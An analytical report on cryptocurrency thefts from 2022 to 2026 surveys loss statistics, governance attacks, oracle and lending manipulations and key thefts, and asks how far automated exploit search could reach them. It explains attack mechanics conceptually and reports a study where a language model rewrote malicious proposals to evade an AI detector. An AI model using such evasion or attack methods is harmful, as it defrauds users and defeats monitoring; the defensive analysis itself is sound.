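| Beyer's 218 without Bybit | 49% | 28% |
| Beyer's 218 | 49% | 23% |
| Beyer's 218 and Binance | 48% | 13% |

The last row leaves out every other theft since March 2026, so it isn't an up-to-date total. It shows that a theft through one compromised laptop could cut the share of losses almost in half while leaving the share of incidents nearly the same. The shares that exclude exchanges are more stable because neither Bybit nor Binance affects them, but they cover a smaller part of the problem.

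The dollar totals also include money that was later frozen or recovered. The National reports that Binance's partners helped freeze roughly $3 billion of the stolen money. Excluding that money would reduce the theft's effect on the table, but the theft would still be the largest on record.

### What the counts for 2025 and 2026 add

Security companies publish more recent figures, but they sell protection against these losses, and each uses its own definitions. Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* attributes 53.0 percent of the $4.0 billion lost in 2025 to failures of access control (which Hacken defines to include stolen keys), 23.8 percent to phishing and 12.8 percent to flaws in contracts. Contract flaws look far more important when measured by number of incidents. CertiK's *Hack3d* report for the same year counts 240 incidents involving flawed code and 248 involving phishing.

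Figures for the first half of 2026 are available from Hacken, CertiK and Beosin. Hacken's are the sum of two quarters, the first reported in BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026) and the second in Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security and Compliance Report* (2026). CertiK's are from *Hack3D* (2026), and Beosin's are from its *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026).

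| Company | Incidents caused by contract flaws | Losses from contract flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Hacken | 72 of 111 (65%) | $174 million of $1,247 million (14%) |
| CertiK | 204 of 344 (59%) | $152 million of $1,316 million (12%) |
| Beosin | 94 of 187 (50%) | $713 million of $1,390 million (51%) |

The three totals are similar, but Beosin attributes more than four times as much money to contract flaws as either Hacken or CertiK does. Much of the difference may come from one theft. In April 2026, attackers took about $290 million from Kelp DAO by feeding false data to the system that approved transfers across its bridge. Hacken and CertiK don't count this as a contract flaw, but Beosin probably does. If so, reclassifying the theft would lower the share of losses Beosin attributes to contract flaws from 51 to 30 percent.

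The label "contract flaw" also covers attacks that the tools don't search for. Hacken applies it to the trap that caught the trading bot JaredFromSubway in June 2026, although the attacker had to exploit the bot's habits. Hacken uses the operator's loss figure of $15 million instead of the independently verified $7.5 million. At the higher figure, the trap accounts for 17 percent of the quarter's losses from contract flaws.

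"Exploit" is an even looser label. CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) classifies 97.1 percent of losses in October 2026 as exploits. That $6.41 billion must include the Binance loss, so almost none of it came from flawed contracts.

Hacken's report on the second quarter of 2026 uses finer categories, which are closer to what the tools target. Manipulated prices, faulty minting or burning of tokens, and inflated balances caused 13 of the quarter's 67 incidents, but only $4.1 million of the $764 million in losses, about 0.5 percent. Adding reentrancy and errors in logic and accounting brings these to 29 incidents (43 percent) and $32.9 million (4 percent of losses). Two thefts, from Kelp DAO and the trading platform Drift, made up three quarters of all losses. Without them, the $32.9 million would be 18 percent of losses.

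The share of incidents within reach of these tools depends on how many small thefts a tracker records. Beyer's list, taken from rekt.news, has 218 thefts from just over four years, while CertiK counted 344 incidents in six months. CertiK's incidents had a median loss of about $139,000 and an average of $3.8 million. The price and balance manipulations collected by Wu and colleagues also include many small cases, and their average loss was $1.9 million, compared with $15.5 million for the price manipulations on Beyer's list.

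Small thefts also seem to be getting more common. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) reports 325 incidents in the first ten months of 2026, up from 120 a year earlier, although losses excluding Binance were slightly lower. Cheaper automated search could explain the increase in incidents. Security specialists quoted in DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* believe that attackers use language models to search old contracts even when they stand to gain only a few hundred dollars. But Hacken found no theft in the second quarter that investigators had firmly traced to AI, and it considers any link between new models and the number of attacks speculative.

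### From types of flaw to successful attacks

The three counts cover flaws of the types the tools look for, but a tool won't succeed on every case. Verite made a profit on 48 percent of its 61 targets, and its total profit of $18.3 million was about 27 percent of what all the targets had lost.

A tool that did as well on the middle count would succeed in about 50 of Beyer's thefts and take roughly $485 million. That is 23 percent of the incidents and 6 percent of the losses, or 26 and 9 percent without centralized exchanges. These figures are rough because most of Verite's money came from one target, Uranium, and few of its targets had lost anything like the sums that dominate Beyer's list.

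A reasonable estimate is therefore that mechanical search could reach a quarter to a half of incidents and 6 to 23 percent of losses. The lower figures assume a success rate like Verite's. The upper figures assume a tool exploits every flaw in the middle count and takes as much as the real attacker did. Leaving out exchanges raises the range for losses to 9 to 32 percent. The upper end is probably too high for 2025 and 2026, because Hacken and CertiK attribute only 12 to 14 percent of losses to contract flaws of all types.

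Better tools would move the estimate toward the upper end. EvoPoC, for example, reproduced nearly all the incidents from earlier fuzzer tests. But a system that could exploit every flaw in the middle count would still cover only a quarter of the losses Beyer counted.

All these estimates also assume that someone runs the tool on the right contract before the attack. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) lists 68 incidents in the first half of 2026 at projects that had published an audit. In 46 of them, the attack came through something the auditors hadn't reviewed, such as a key, a website or a newer contract. The 20 attacks on code that auditors had reviewed caused only 5 percent of the losses. Developers who ran a search tool only on the code they sent to auditors would have missed most of the other attacks, including some that a search of all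 their live contracts might have caught.

The losses outside the tools' reach don't measure how much theft requires an understanding of people. Beyer groups stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and governance attacks as "human-vector" attacks, and with Ronin added they account for 58 percent of losses. But he defines them only as attacks whose cause lies outside the contract's code. The group includes the $200 million theft from Mixin Network, where intruders obtained the credentials for a cloud database. A thief might get such credentials by deceiving an employee or by finding a flaw in a server, and only the deception depends on predicting what a person will do.

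## Case reports: attacks through protocol governance

Beyer counts governance attacks among the "human-vector" thefts, but they differ widely in how much the attacker had to know about people. In the largest, the attacker borrowed enough votes to pass a proposal alone. Others depended on voters trusting a misleading description or not voting, and some disputes ended in negotiation.

### How token voting works

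Many DeFi protocols belong to a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, whose members vote on changes to the contracts and on how to spend a shared treasury. Members usually get one vote for each governance token they hold, and anyone can buy the tokens. One vote per account wouldn't work because a person can open any number of accounts.

A proposal has two parts, a description for people to read and code that runs if the proposal passes. The voting process doesn't normally check that the code matches the description.

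*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how a DAO usually handles a proposal. A member with enough tokens submits it. After a delay, the contract records how many votes each account has, and voting then stays open for a fixed period, typically several days. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and the votes reach a minimum number, the quorum. Many DAOs add a second delay, the timelock, before anyone can run the proposal's code. In most of the 26 DAOs measured, tokens count only if their owners have already delegated the votes to an account. On average, only 5 percent of a DAO's tokens were used in a vote.

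In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found that eight of 48 DAOs with large treasuries had no delay before voting. Half of the 48 vote on the blockchain, where contracts enforce the result. The other half vote on a separate website and generally rely on trusted people to carry out the decision. A program that only calls contracts could complete an attack on the first kind of DAO, but it would need those people's cooperation to complete one on the second.

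### Beanstalk: borrowed votes and a day's wait

Beanstalk issued a token meant to be worth one dollar. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the losses from the attack of 17 April 2022 at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately once it was 24 hours old. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the contract counted the votes each account held at that instant, not those in an earlier record. The attacker could therefore submit a proposal, wait a day and borrow the votes for a single transaction.

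| Step | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| Deposit tokens to gain the right to make a proposal | Mechanical: a rule in the contract |
| Submit code that transfers Beanstalk's assets | Mechanical: an input to the contract |
| Describe the proposal as a donation to Ukraine | What readers believe, though the attacker didn't need their votes |
| Wait 24 hours | Whether anyone notices and intervenes |
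| Borrow about $1 billion, gain two thirds of the votes, execute the proposal and repay the loan | Mechanical: one atomic transaction |

Suppose other users hold V votes, and depositing borrowed money creates x more. The attacker has a two-thirds majority when

x / (V + x) ≥ 2/3, or x ≥ 2V.

V is a number in the contract's state, so a program can work out how much to borrow without knowing anything about the voters.

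A profit search could find most of this plan if its action list included proposing, voting and executing, and if it could move the forked chain's clock forward. *Clockwork Finance* had already shown a program finding a flash-loan attack on a simple vote. The proposal would be the hardest part to find, because it can need the kinds of hard-to-guess inputs that Verite often failed to produce. Designers could avoid this problem by supplying a ready-made action that proposes a transfer of the assets, so that the search would only have to put a few steps in order.

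On a fork, a day passes instantly and nobody reads the proposal. On the real blockchain, the attacker's expected gain was

(1 − q)G − c,

where q is the chance that somebody stops the attack, G is the profit if it succeeds and c is the cost of trying. A search on a fork in effect sets q to zero. That is a mistake about people, but it mattered little here because the attacker borrowed the votes only at the end and so had little to lose. Even with a 99 percent chance of failure, the expected gain would have been $760,000 before costs. The attack needed a day without interference, but the attacker didn't have to predict one to find it worth trying.

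### Build Finance and BonkDAO: bought votes and few voters

If a DAO records voting power before voting starts, a flash loan doesn't help an attacker, who has to hold the tokens while other members can respond.

Build Finance was a DAO that funded new projects. On 9 February 2022, somebody proposed giving themselves the power to create BUILD, its governance token. According to The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000*, a moderator warned members on the chat service Discord, and the proposal failed. The attacker moved their tokens to another wallet and tried again the next day. Few members noticed, and the proposal passed. The attacker had disabled Discord features that would have alerted more people, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"*. The attacker then created more than a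 billion BUILD (Beosin, 2022) and drained exchange pools that traded it.

A profit search with control of the token could easily find the mechanical step of creating tokens and selling them into pools. But it would discard the change of wallet and the disabled alerts, which helped the attacker by keeping people from voting but don't affect profit on a fork. The attacker lost the first vote and won the second the next day. Unless they bought many more tokens in between, they had roughly the same voting power both times and won because fewer people were paying attention.

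A larger case followed in July 2026 at BonkDAO, which managed funds for the joke cryptocurrency BONK. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reports that a proposal was presented as a new governance model but openly listed a transfer of 4.4 trillion BONK to an outside address. It was public for a week. On the last day, one address voted in favor with 882 billion BONK, just enough to reach the quorum. Only six other addresses voted.

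The votes cost about $4.4 million, according to Cryptoast's *BonkDAO ciblé par une attaque de gouvernance*, and the transfer was worth $21.2 million. The quorum was 1 percent of all BONK, so opponents holding slightly more than 1 percent could have defeated the proposal. BTC-ECHO's *Angreifer raubt BonkDAO mit einem einzigen Vote aus* reports that more than 18,000 members didn't vote. A program could have calculated the price of reaching the quorum, but it couldn't have predicted from the contracts alone that those members would do nothing.

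### Tornado Cash: a proposal that voters approved

Tornado Cash mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In May 2023, an attacker proposed penalizing some of the service's operators for cheating and said that the proposal's code used the same logic as an earlier proposal. Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* reports that the new proposal's code also contained a function for deleting itself. After voters in the Tornado Cash DAO approved the proposal, the attacker deleted the code and put different code at the same address, which still had the DAO's approval. According to OpenZeppelin (2023), the replacement code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough to control the DAO.

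Replacing the code was mechanical, but to get the votes the attacker had to write a proposal that real people would accept, and chose to imitate one they had already trusted. A search run on a fork of the chain can't test whether a proposal would persuade voters, because the fork has none. Adding simulated voters who approve everything wouldn't help, because the search's best plan against almost any DAO would then be to propose taking the whole treasury.

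A program could follow the rule "copy a proposal that passed" without understanding why it works, but the rule isn't reliable. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an attacker who copied an earlier proposal at BigCap DAO in September 2023, and voters there rejected the copy.

The Tornado Cash attacker sold about 470,000 TORN tokens (Fortune, 2023) and also proposed canceling the stolen votes. TORN's price fell more than 36 percent after the attack, then rose 8 percent after the proposal (Blockworks, *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*). The value of any tokens the attacker still held therefore depended partly on what other people expected the attacker to do next.

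Another suspicious proposal at Tornado Cash, in 2026, relied on people checking only the beginning of an address. According to Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces 'malicious' governance attack, researchers warn*, it would have replaced the address of the governance contract with one that had the same first 15 characters. Contracts use the whole address, so the resemblance doesn't affect what the code does, and a search for profit on a fork would have no reason to produce it.

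### Checking a proposal against its description

In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a tool to detect proposals whose code doesn't match their description. It first collects past voters' addresses and the DAO's timing rules from the blockchain. It then forks the blockchain just after somebody submits a proposal, casts the past voters' votes in favor, moves time forward and runs the proposal's code. The simulation can assume that voters approve everything because it tests what would happen if the proposal passed.

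For each action, a language model then has to quote a passage from the description that accounts for it. If the action is risky, such as a transfer, the passage must name an address, an amount or a specific operation. On 144 proposals, the model caught all the mismatches this way. When the researchers just asked the same model whether the code did anything malicious or hidden, it caught 47 percent of them.

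On a larger set of 3,864 proposals, the tool detected 98.3 percent of the mismatches, and 81.7 percent of its warnings were correct. The team also ran it on 10,190 proposals that DAOs had already carried out. It flagged 671, and reviewers confirmed 544 of them, judging 475 careless and 69 malicious. One malicious proposal, whose entire description was the letter "a", moved 90 ETH.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite malicious descriptions to evade the tool. The model succeeded in about 20 percent of attempts when it knew the tool's general method and 30 percent when it had the tool's exact instructions. Another model judged whether voters would be misled, so the result doesn't show how real voters would react. But it suggests that a program could automate the deceptive part of a governance attack if it could tailor text to its readers, which a mind-blind system by design can't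 do.

This check would probably have missed the replacement at Tornado Cash, because a test run before the vote would have used the original code. The check also helps only if someone acts on the warning. Faridi (2026) reports in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* that in August 2026, Binance's monitoring detected a proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury less than 48 hours before it could take effect.

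### Compound: a close vote and a settlement

In 2024, a group called the Golden Boys tried to move 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, from the treasury of the lending platform Compound into a product the group had created. The group presented this as an investment that would earn income for the DAO. Critics considered it an attack, and a security adviser to Compound linked several accounts that were buying COMP to the group's proposals.

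The group's leader, who uses the name Humpy, made a first proposal in May, but it was later withdrawn. Two votes followed in July. The figures come from Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) and The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*.

| | Proposal 279 (submitted 15 July) | Proposal 289 (submitted 24 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in favor | 118,530 | 682,191 |
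| Votes against | 578,660 | 633,636 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

Support grew by more than 560,000 votes and opposition by 55,000. A forecast of a 10% rise in opposition would have been almost exactly right.

But the group never received the money. Compound's delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, quickly drafted new defenses, including a delay before proposals take effect. On 30 July, The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reported a settlement in which the group would cancel the transfer and Compound would develop a product that paid income to COMP holders. A program that stopped at the vote count would have recorded that the group controlled $24 million. But the outcome depended on what each side thought the other would do next, as it did when Mango Markets' members voted on a settlement with their attacker.

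### Defenders with moves of their own

The members of Indexed Finance, a largely inactive protocol, had a stronger bargaining position. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how an attacker bought tokens in November 2023 and proposed taking the protocol's remaining assets. A founder called for votes against the proposal, and members narrowly defeated it. They then proposed sending the assets somewhere nobody could ever reach them.

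A second attacker had enough tokens to outvote the members, but had bought them too late to vote on the members' proposal, which would take effect first. Neither side wanted the assets destroyed, so they negotiated through messages attached to transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The members' threat to destroy the assets could work only if the attacker believed they would carry it out.

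The defenders of Neutron, a blockchain that had entered maintenance mode in June 2026, acted after losing the vote. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on tokens and gained control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The operators of Neutron and of a connected blockchain, Cosmos Hub, paused both networks. Cosmos Hub's operators also moved about 1.73 million Cosmos Hub tokens out of the attacker's wallet. The attacker got away with $1.8 million of the $9.5 million. A search on a fork of Neutron would have counted the full amount as profit, because it tests only contract calls, and pausing a blockchain isn't one.

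### What the surveys count

Feichtinger and colleagues classified 28 incidents at DAOs by method, and some involved more than one. In 14, someone used tokens they had bought, borrowed or already held. Nine exploited flaws in code, nine exploited voters' behavior or the websites voters used, and four involved bribery. Almost all the problems auditors had reported, by contrast, were in code. Neodyme, a security company, argues that social engineering should be the main concern in attacks on DAOs.

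*Mind the Gap* gives deception a larger role. It reports that a mismatch between description and code was central in 26 of 33 attacks, with losses of about $201 million. Most of those losses must come from Beanstalk, where the description was false but the borrowed votes decided the result. A false description therefore doesn't prove that an attack depended on deceiving anyone.

The surveys also show the limits of scoring a DAO's risk from public numbers. In March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues recorded that three accounts each held more Hifi tokens than all of its voters had delegated, so any one of them could have gained a majority. The same survey valued Hifi's treasury at zero, which suggested there was little to steal. In October 2026, a last-minute vote gave an attacker control, and about $1 million of collateral moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO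 Control*. The collateral was in lending contracts that the DAO controlled.

### Can turnout statistics replace an understanding of voters?

A program can treat buying or borrowing votes as a cost. If Q is the quorum and N is the number of votes against, an attacker needs the larger of Q and N + 1 votes to pass a proposal. The program can read Q from the contract and calculate the cost of buying tokens from exchange pools, as it would for any other trade. N depends on whether members notice the proposal, trust its description and organize against it.

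An attacker can avoid predicting N by buying enough votes to win regardless. Where tokens must be delegated in advance, N can't exceed the number of delegated votes, which is public. But this is expensive, and Feichtinger and colleagues found no DAO for which the two large exchanges they examined held that many tokens.

A simpler way is to forecast N from past votes. Average turnout doesn't represent anyone's beliefs or goals, so a system with no model of other minds could use it. This would have worked well at Compound, where opposition barely changed between the two July votes, and an assumption of low turnout would have worked at BonkDAO.

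A forecast based on past turnout would have failed at Build Finance, where the result changed within days. Past turnout mostly reflects routine proposals, and people may behave differently when somebody tells them that a proposal is a theft. A better statistical model could include whether a moderator had posted a warning, how long voting would stay open and how much money was at stake. Statistics can replace a detailed understanding of voters in many cases, and this model could still be a simple formula with no account of what they think. But a program that used it would no longer be mind-blind, because it would predict how people respond to what the attacker does.

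Statistics also do little to predict responses that have rarely happened before. A record of past votes wouldn't have predicted that Indexed Finance's members would threaten to destroy their own assets. Someone might have predicted it by considering what the members wanted and what they would rather lose than hand over.

How much this matters depends on the cost of a failed attempt. The Neutron attacker would have broken even by succeeding about once in 90 attempts, even counting only the $1.8 million that got out. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), a summary of a press report, describes a more extreme case in which the votes cost about $951. At such prices, a program with no model of voters could fail on nearly every attempt without losing money overall. At Compound, the tokens behind the winning votes were worth about $33 million,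 more than the $24 million transfer. The supporters kept their tokens, but a 10 percent fall in COMP's price would have cost them about $3.3 million if they owned them all, so misjudging how other holders would react could have been expensive.

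## Case reports: attacks that depend on traders, key holders and negotiators

Other traders can affect the result of any attack that involves a market and lasts longer than one atomic transaction, as they could at Compound. In three attacks on trading and lending platforms between 2022 and 2025, the attacker's profit depended on what other traders or the people running the platform did next.

### Mango Markets: a few minutes on three exchanges

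Mango Markets was a trading platform that lent customers money against the value of their positions on it, including perpetual futures, which are contracts that gain or lose value with a token's price and never expire. On 11 October 2022, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025), the trader Avraham Eisenberg put $5 million into two accounts. He used one to bet that Mango's own token, MNGO, would rise, and the other to take the opposite side of that bet.

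Together the two bets could neither gain nor lose, but Mango valued each account separately. If the bet covers N tokens and the price rises from p₀ to p₁, one account gains

N × (p₁ − p₀)

and the other loses the same amount. A trader can borrow real money against the gain and abandon the losing account, leaving other customers to bear the loss.

Eisenberg raised the price of MNGO by buying it on three exchanges that fed Mango's price oracle. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) reports that he then borrowed against the first account and sold his MNGO. The price fell, which made the second account's bet profitable, so he borrowed against that one too. In total he took more than $100 million, almost everything on the platform.

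A program could derive the two-account plan from Mango's rules, much as an optimizer can solve the toy example with the pool and the lender. The effect of the purchases on the price was harder to calculate. In a constant-product pool, a formula fixes how far a purchase moves the price. An exchange with an order book matches a purchase with offers people have posted, which they can add or withdraw at any moment. Companies ran two of the three exchanges, FTX and AscendEX, so a forked chain wouldn't have contained their order books.

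If MNGO's holders had sold heavily as the price rose, Eisenberg would have had to spend more to reach the same price and would have lost more when it fell. But the holders had only minutes to react, so a rough forecast of their selling, based on past trading volumes, might have been good enough without modelling their thinking.

### CRV: a short sale that other traders reversed

Eisenberg's next plan gave other people much more time to react. In October 2022 he posted ideas for attacking the lending platform Aave, using the token REN as his example. Within weeks, Aave froze borrowing of REN and several other tokens. In *Short Squeeze in DeFi Lending Market*, Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer (2023) say his posts probably prompted the freeze, though they can't be certain.

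In November Eisenberg sold short CRV, the token of the exchange Curve. A short seller borrows a token and sells it, hoping to buy it back more cheaply before repaying the loan. He deposited about 39 million USDC with Aave on 13 November and borrowed 77 million CRV over the month. Borrowing nearly all of Aave's available CRV pushed the annual interest rate to about 300 percent, though this was less than 1 percent a day. On 22 November he moved 60 million CRV to the exchange OKX, where trading volume rose far above normal.

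CRV's price fell by about 20 percent. Later the same day it jumped by about 75 percent, and Eisenberg's position was liquidated, meaning that others paid off his debt in return for his collateral at a discount. Aave allows this when a loan's health factor falls below 1. For a loan with one kind of collateral, the health factor is

H = l × C / D,

where C is the value of the collateral, D is the value of the debt and l is a limit set by the platform, 0.89 in this case. Eisenberg's collateral was in dollars and his debt was in CRV, so D rose with the price of CRV. The debt equals the collateral when H is 0.89. A price rise of about 12 percent was therefore enough to take the loan from the point where liquidation could begin to the point where the collateral no longer covered the debt. Heimbach and colleagues found that this happened within minutes. Aave was left with more than $1.5 million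 in debt that it couldn't recover, four times its previous total.

*Toxic Liquidation Spirals* (Warmuz, Chaudhary and Pinna, 2022) attributes this loss to Aave's liquidation rules, not the price movement. Suppose a borrower owes $97 against $100 of collateral, and liquidators receive $1.05 of collateral for every dollar they repay. If a liquidator repays $40 and takes $42, the borrower owes $57 against $58 of collateral, and the lender's safety margin has shrunk from $3 to $1. Each further liquidation makes the loan less safe. The paper proposes stopping liquidations once a loan passes a threshold. A program could calculate this part of the loss from the rules, but it would still have to forecast the price rise that triggered it.

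Many people thought Eisenberg was trying to force the liquidation of a loan taken out by Curve's founder, Michael Egorov, who had borrowed against a large holding of CRV. A forced sale of that collateral would have pushed the price down further. Egorov's health factor was around 1.5. If his collateral was all CRV and his debt was in dollars, the price would have had to fall by a third before anyone could liquidate him, and a 20 percent fall would have left him at 1.2. He also had the money to add more collateral, and he did. Heimbach and colleagues call the supposed plan fanciful. They suggest a simpler reason: Eisenberg chose CRV because the amount available to borrow on Aave was more than 15 percent of the token's total market value.

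A search program could easily have used that ratio. It might also have overrated the plan against Egorov, because he never adds collateral on a forked chain. Aave behaved much as a fixed model would predict, since most of the selling happened in one day. Changing Aave's limits required a vote that took several days, but the traders who drove the price back up could act without one.

### JELLY: the settlement price changes

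Hyperliquid is an exchange for perpetual futures that runs on its own blockchain. In March 2025, a trader there bet against a small token called JELLY in one account and in favor of it in others, while the token's price rose sharply on outside markets. When the losing account could no longer cover its losses, the exchange transferred the bet to a pool of customers' money under its rules. The pool was soon down more than $10 million.

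By the formula from the Mango case, the winning accounts should have gained N × (p₁ − p₀). But Hyperliquid's validators, who run the blockchain, voted to end trading in JELLY and settle the bets at $0.0095, although the token was trading at several times that price elsewhere. This removed the trader's expected gain, and the pool ended with a profit of about $700,000.

A program could have read every rule of the exchange and still miscalculated the profit, because people changed the price that those rules used. Aave has also made it easier to intervene. In its newer version, according to Heimbach and colleagues, members can elect a risk administrator who can change its limits without a vote. A search that treats the limits as fixed is therefore less reliable.

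### Kava Lend: many transactions, mostly arithmetic

An attack can take days and still require little or no prediction of other people. In November 2026, someone took about 55.2 million KAVA tokens from Kava Lend, the Kava blockchain's lending platform. The Block reconstructed the attack from public records before Kava published its own report.

Kava Lend calculated depositors' earnings by dividing the interest due from borrowers by the market's net supply of a token. With $1 of interest and a supply of $1,000, each deposited dollar earns a tenth of a cent, but if the supply figure is only $0.01, each deposited dollar appears to earn $100. The code skipped the division when the supply was exactly zero, but had no safeguard for values just above zero.

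The attacker reduced the net supply in a nearly empty market for the dollar token BUSD to $0.00000002. In three minutes, the recorded value of deposits grew about 243,000-fold. The attacker's deposit, which must have been about $5,100, now counted as $1.25 billion of collateral. The attacker borrowed against it 127 times and emptied the KAVA pool in just over 90 minutes.

These steps suit a mechanical search. Verite found a comparable division error in the SUT contract by trying small amounts, and CPMM-Exploiter repeats a useful step until the attack is profitable. A tool would also have to let time pass on the fork so that the false interest could build up. The attacker had been making deposits and loans in the BUSD market since 8 November, but nothing in the public account suggests that these preparations were meant to influence anyone.

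The attack did depend on nobody stopping it. Kava first publicly acknowledged the problem more than seven hours after the attack began. Such a delay isn't guaranteed. In August, the operators of the Cronos blockchain halted their whole network after an attack on another lending platform, Tectonic.

Other traders still affected what the attacker earned. The stolen KAVA was worth about $3.76 million at the pre-attack price. The attacker moved about 49.2 million tokens to another blockchain and sold most of them for about $2.09 million, as KAVA's price fell by 39 percent. Verite's method of selling everything on the fork would have captured how the attacker's own sales moved the pools' prices, but not the effect of sales by worried holders.

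### Can a protocol be deceived?

A jury convicted Eisenberg over the Mango trades in 2024, and Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the convictions in May 2025. He vacated two because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. For the third, wire fraud, he had to decide whether Eisenberg had misrepresented anything to Mango.

Prosecutors argued that by borrowing, Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable and that its value did not come from manipulation. The judge rejected this because Mango automatically measured the collateral at its current market price, had no rule against manipulation and did not formally require borrowers to repay. WilmerHale points out that the judge nevertheless found that Eisenberg had manipulated MNGO's price on other exchanges.

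The government has appealed Eisenberg's acquittal, and the appeal appears to be still undecided. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, prosecutors compare Mango's algorithm to the programs that banks use to approve loans. They argue that people controlled the algorithm and could change or pause the platform, as they did in response to Eisenberg.

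Mango's contracts applied a rule to a price and had no beliefs for Eisenberg to change, whatever the courts decide about fraud. There were people who could pause the platform, but he only had to finish before they acted and didn't have to persuade them of anything.

### Stolen keys and disguised transactions

Some thefts require deceiving a person. The holder of a blockchain account signs its transactions with a private key, a secret number of up to 256 binary digits. The blockchain accepts any signature that matches the account, regardless of who made it or why. A search program can't realistically guess the key, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

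It can't obtain the key by calling contracts either, because a properly kept key isn't part of any contract's state. In Qin and colleagues' formulation, each step of an attack turns one blockchain state into another, and tricking an employee doesn't do that. Bartoletti and Zunino's theory takes the attacker's private keys as given and doesn't cover acquiring new ones. It can be used to calculate how much someone with a particular key could take, which would help a defender decide how many signatures a vault should require.

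In March 2022, intruders stole about $620 million from the Ronin bridge. Ronin had nine validators, and signatures from five were enough to approve a withdrawal. The intruders obtained five keys, reportedly after approaching an engineer with a fake job offer. Ronin's operators didn't notice the theft for six days.

In February 2025, thieves took about 401,000 ETH, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit by tricking its key holders into signing for them. The staff believed they were making a routine transfer from offline storage. Al-Ahed News' *FBI Blames North Korea for Largest Crypto Heist in History*, compiled from agency reports, describes a manipulated signing screen that hid a change to the logic of the underlying contract. As in the Tornado Cash vote, people approved code that did not match the description they were given.

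### The largest thefts of 2026

The hackers who stole $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 began their campaign in June, according to findings that Binance published on 3 November and The Straits Times reported in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance had at first suspected that the theft began with one engineer's laptop. The findings describe how an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance detected this and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned about the team. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code.

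By 20 October the hackers had used one of Binance's internal AI tools and controlled the computers of two wallet developers. They began the theft nine days later. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies involvement. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes a Binance statement that the attack was not "a single isolated breach or a simple phishing incident".

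Different parts of this attack required different amounts of knowledge about people. The tampered tool could work on anyone who downloaded it. The interviews had to convince a particular engineer, which probably meant understanding what a job seeker would expect and responding to what the engineer said. Once inside, the hackers dealt mostly with computers. An AI that knew engineering but not people might manage that last part, but a search over contract states couldn't, because it doesn't cover Binance's internal computers.

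Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats during 2026. As with cheap governance attacks, hackers who make that many attempts don't need to predict each person accurately. But they still need an approach that occasionally works on people, and a search on a fork can't show which approaches do.

The exchange Bitget lost roughly $350 million in September, according to The Paypers' *Binance hit by USD 6.3 bln hack tied to North Korea* (2026). Kelp DAO lost $292 million in April. The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN* reports that LayerZero, whose system carried messages for Kelp's bridge, traced the theft to a six-week breach by the same North Korean group. LayerZero also said that Kelp had cut the number of independent verifiers required to approve a message from two to one, while Kelp said that LayerZero had approved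 the arrangement. A program could have read that number and warned that a single verifier protected a very large sum, but it couldn't have found the breach of the systems behind that verifier by searching contract states.

It isn't yet clear whether the theft from the exchange Chainflip in November 2026 involved deceiving anyone. Chainflip splits the keys to its vaults into shares held by up to 150 validators, 100 of whom must take part in each signature. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the loss at about $12.6 million and attributes it to stolen key shares. The attacker produced valid signatures for transactions the protocol had never requested. Chainflip normally numbers its withdrawals in sequence, but The Block reports that one of the attacker's transactions carried a 39-digit number instead of one near 315,000. The transaction still went through because its signature was valid.

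Chainflip's initial accounts don't explain how the attacker got enough key shares. The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) mentions that the attacker had registered a validator account. The theft may have been purely technical if a flaw in the signing software exposed the shares, but it depended on people if the attacker tricked validators. Until Chainflip explains the method, the case is not evidence for either view.

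### What the attacker keeps

A profit function assigns a value to an attack when its last transaction runs. The table compares that value with what the attacker had left after other people responded.

| Theft | Value taken | What happened next | Left with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango, 2022 | about $110 million | $67 million returned in a settlement | about $43 million, before trading costs |
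| Euler, 2023 | $197 million | nearly all returned | very little |
| Kava Lend, 2026 | $3.76 million | token price fell | about $2.09 million from sales, plus unsold tokens |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.36 billion | about $2.7 billion frozen | at most about $3.7 billion |

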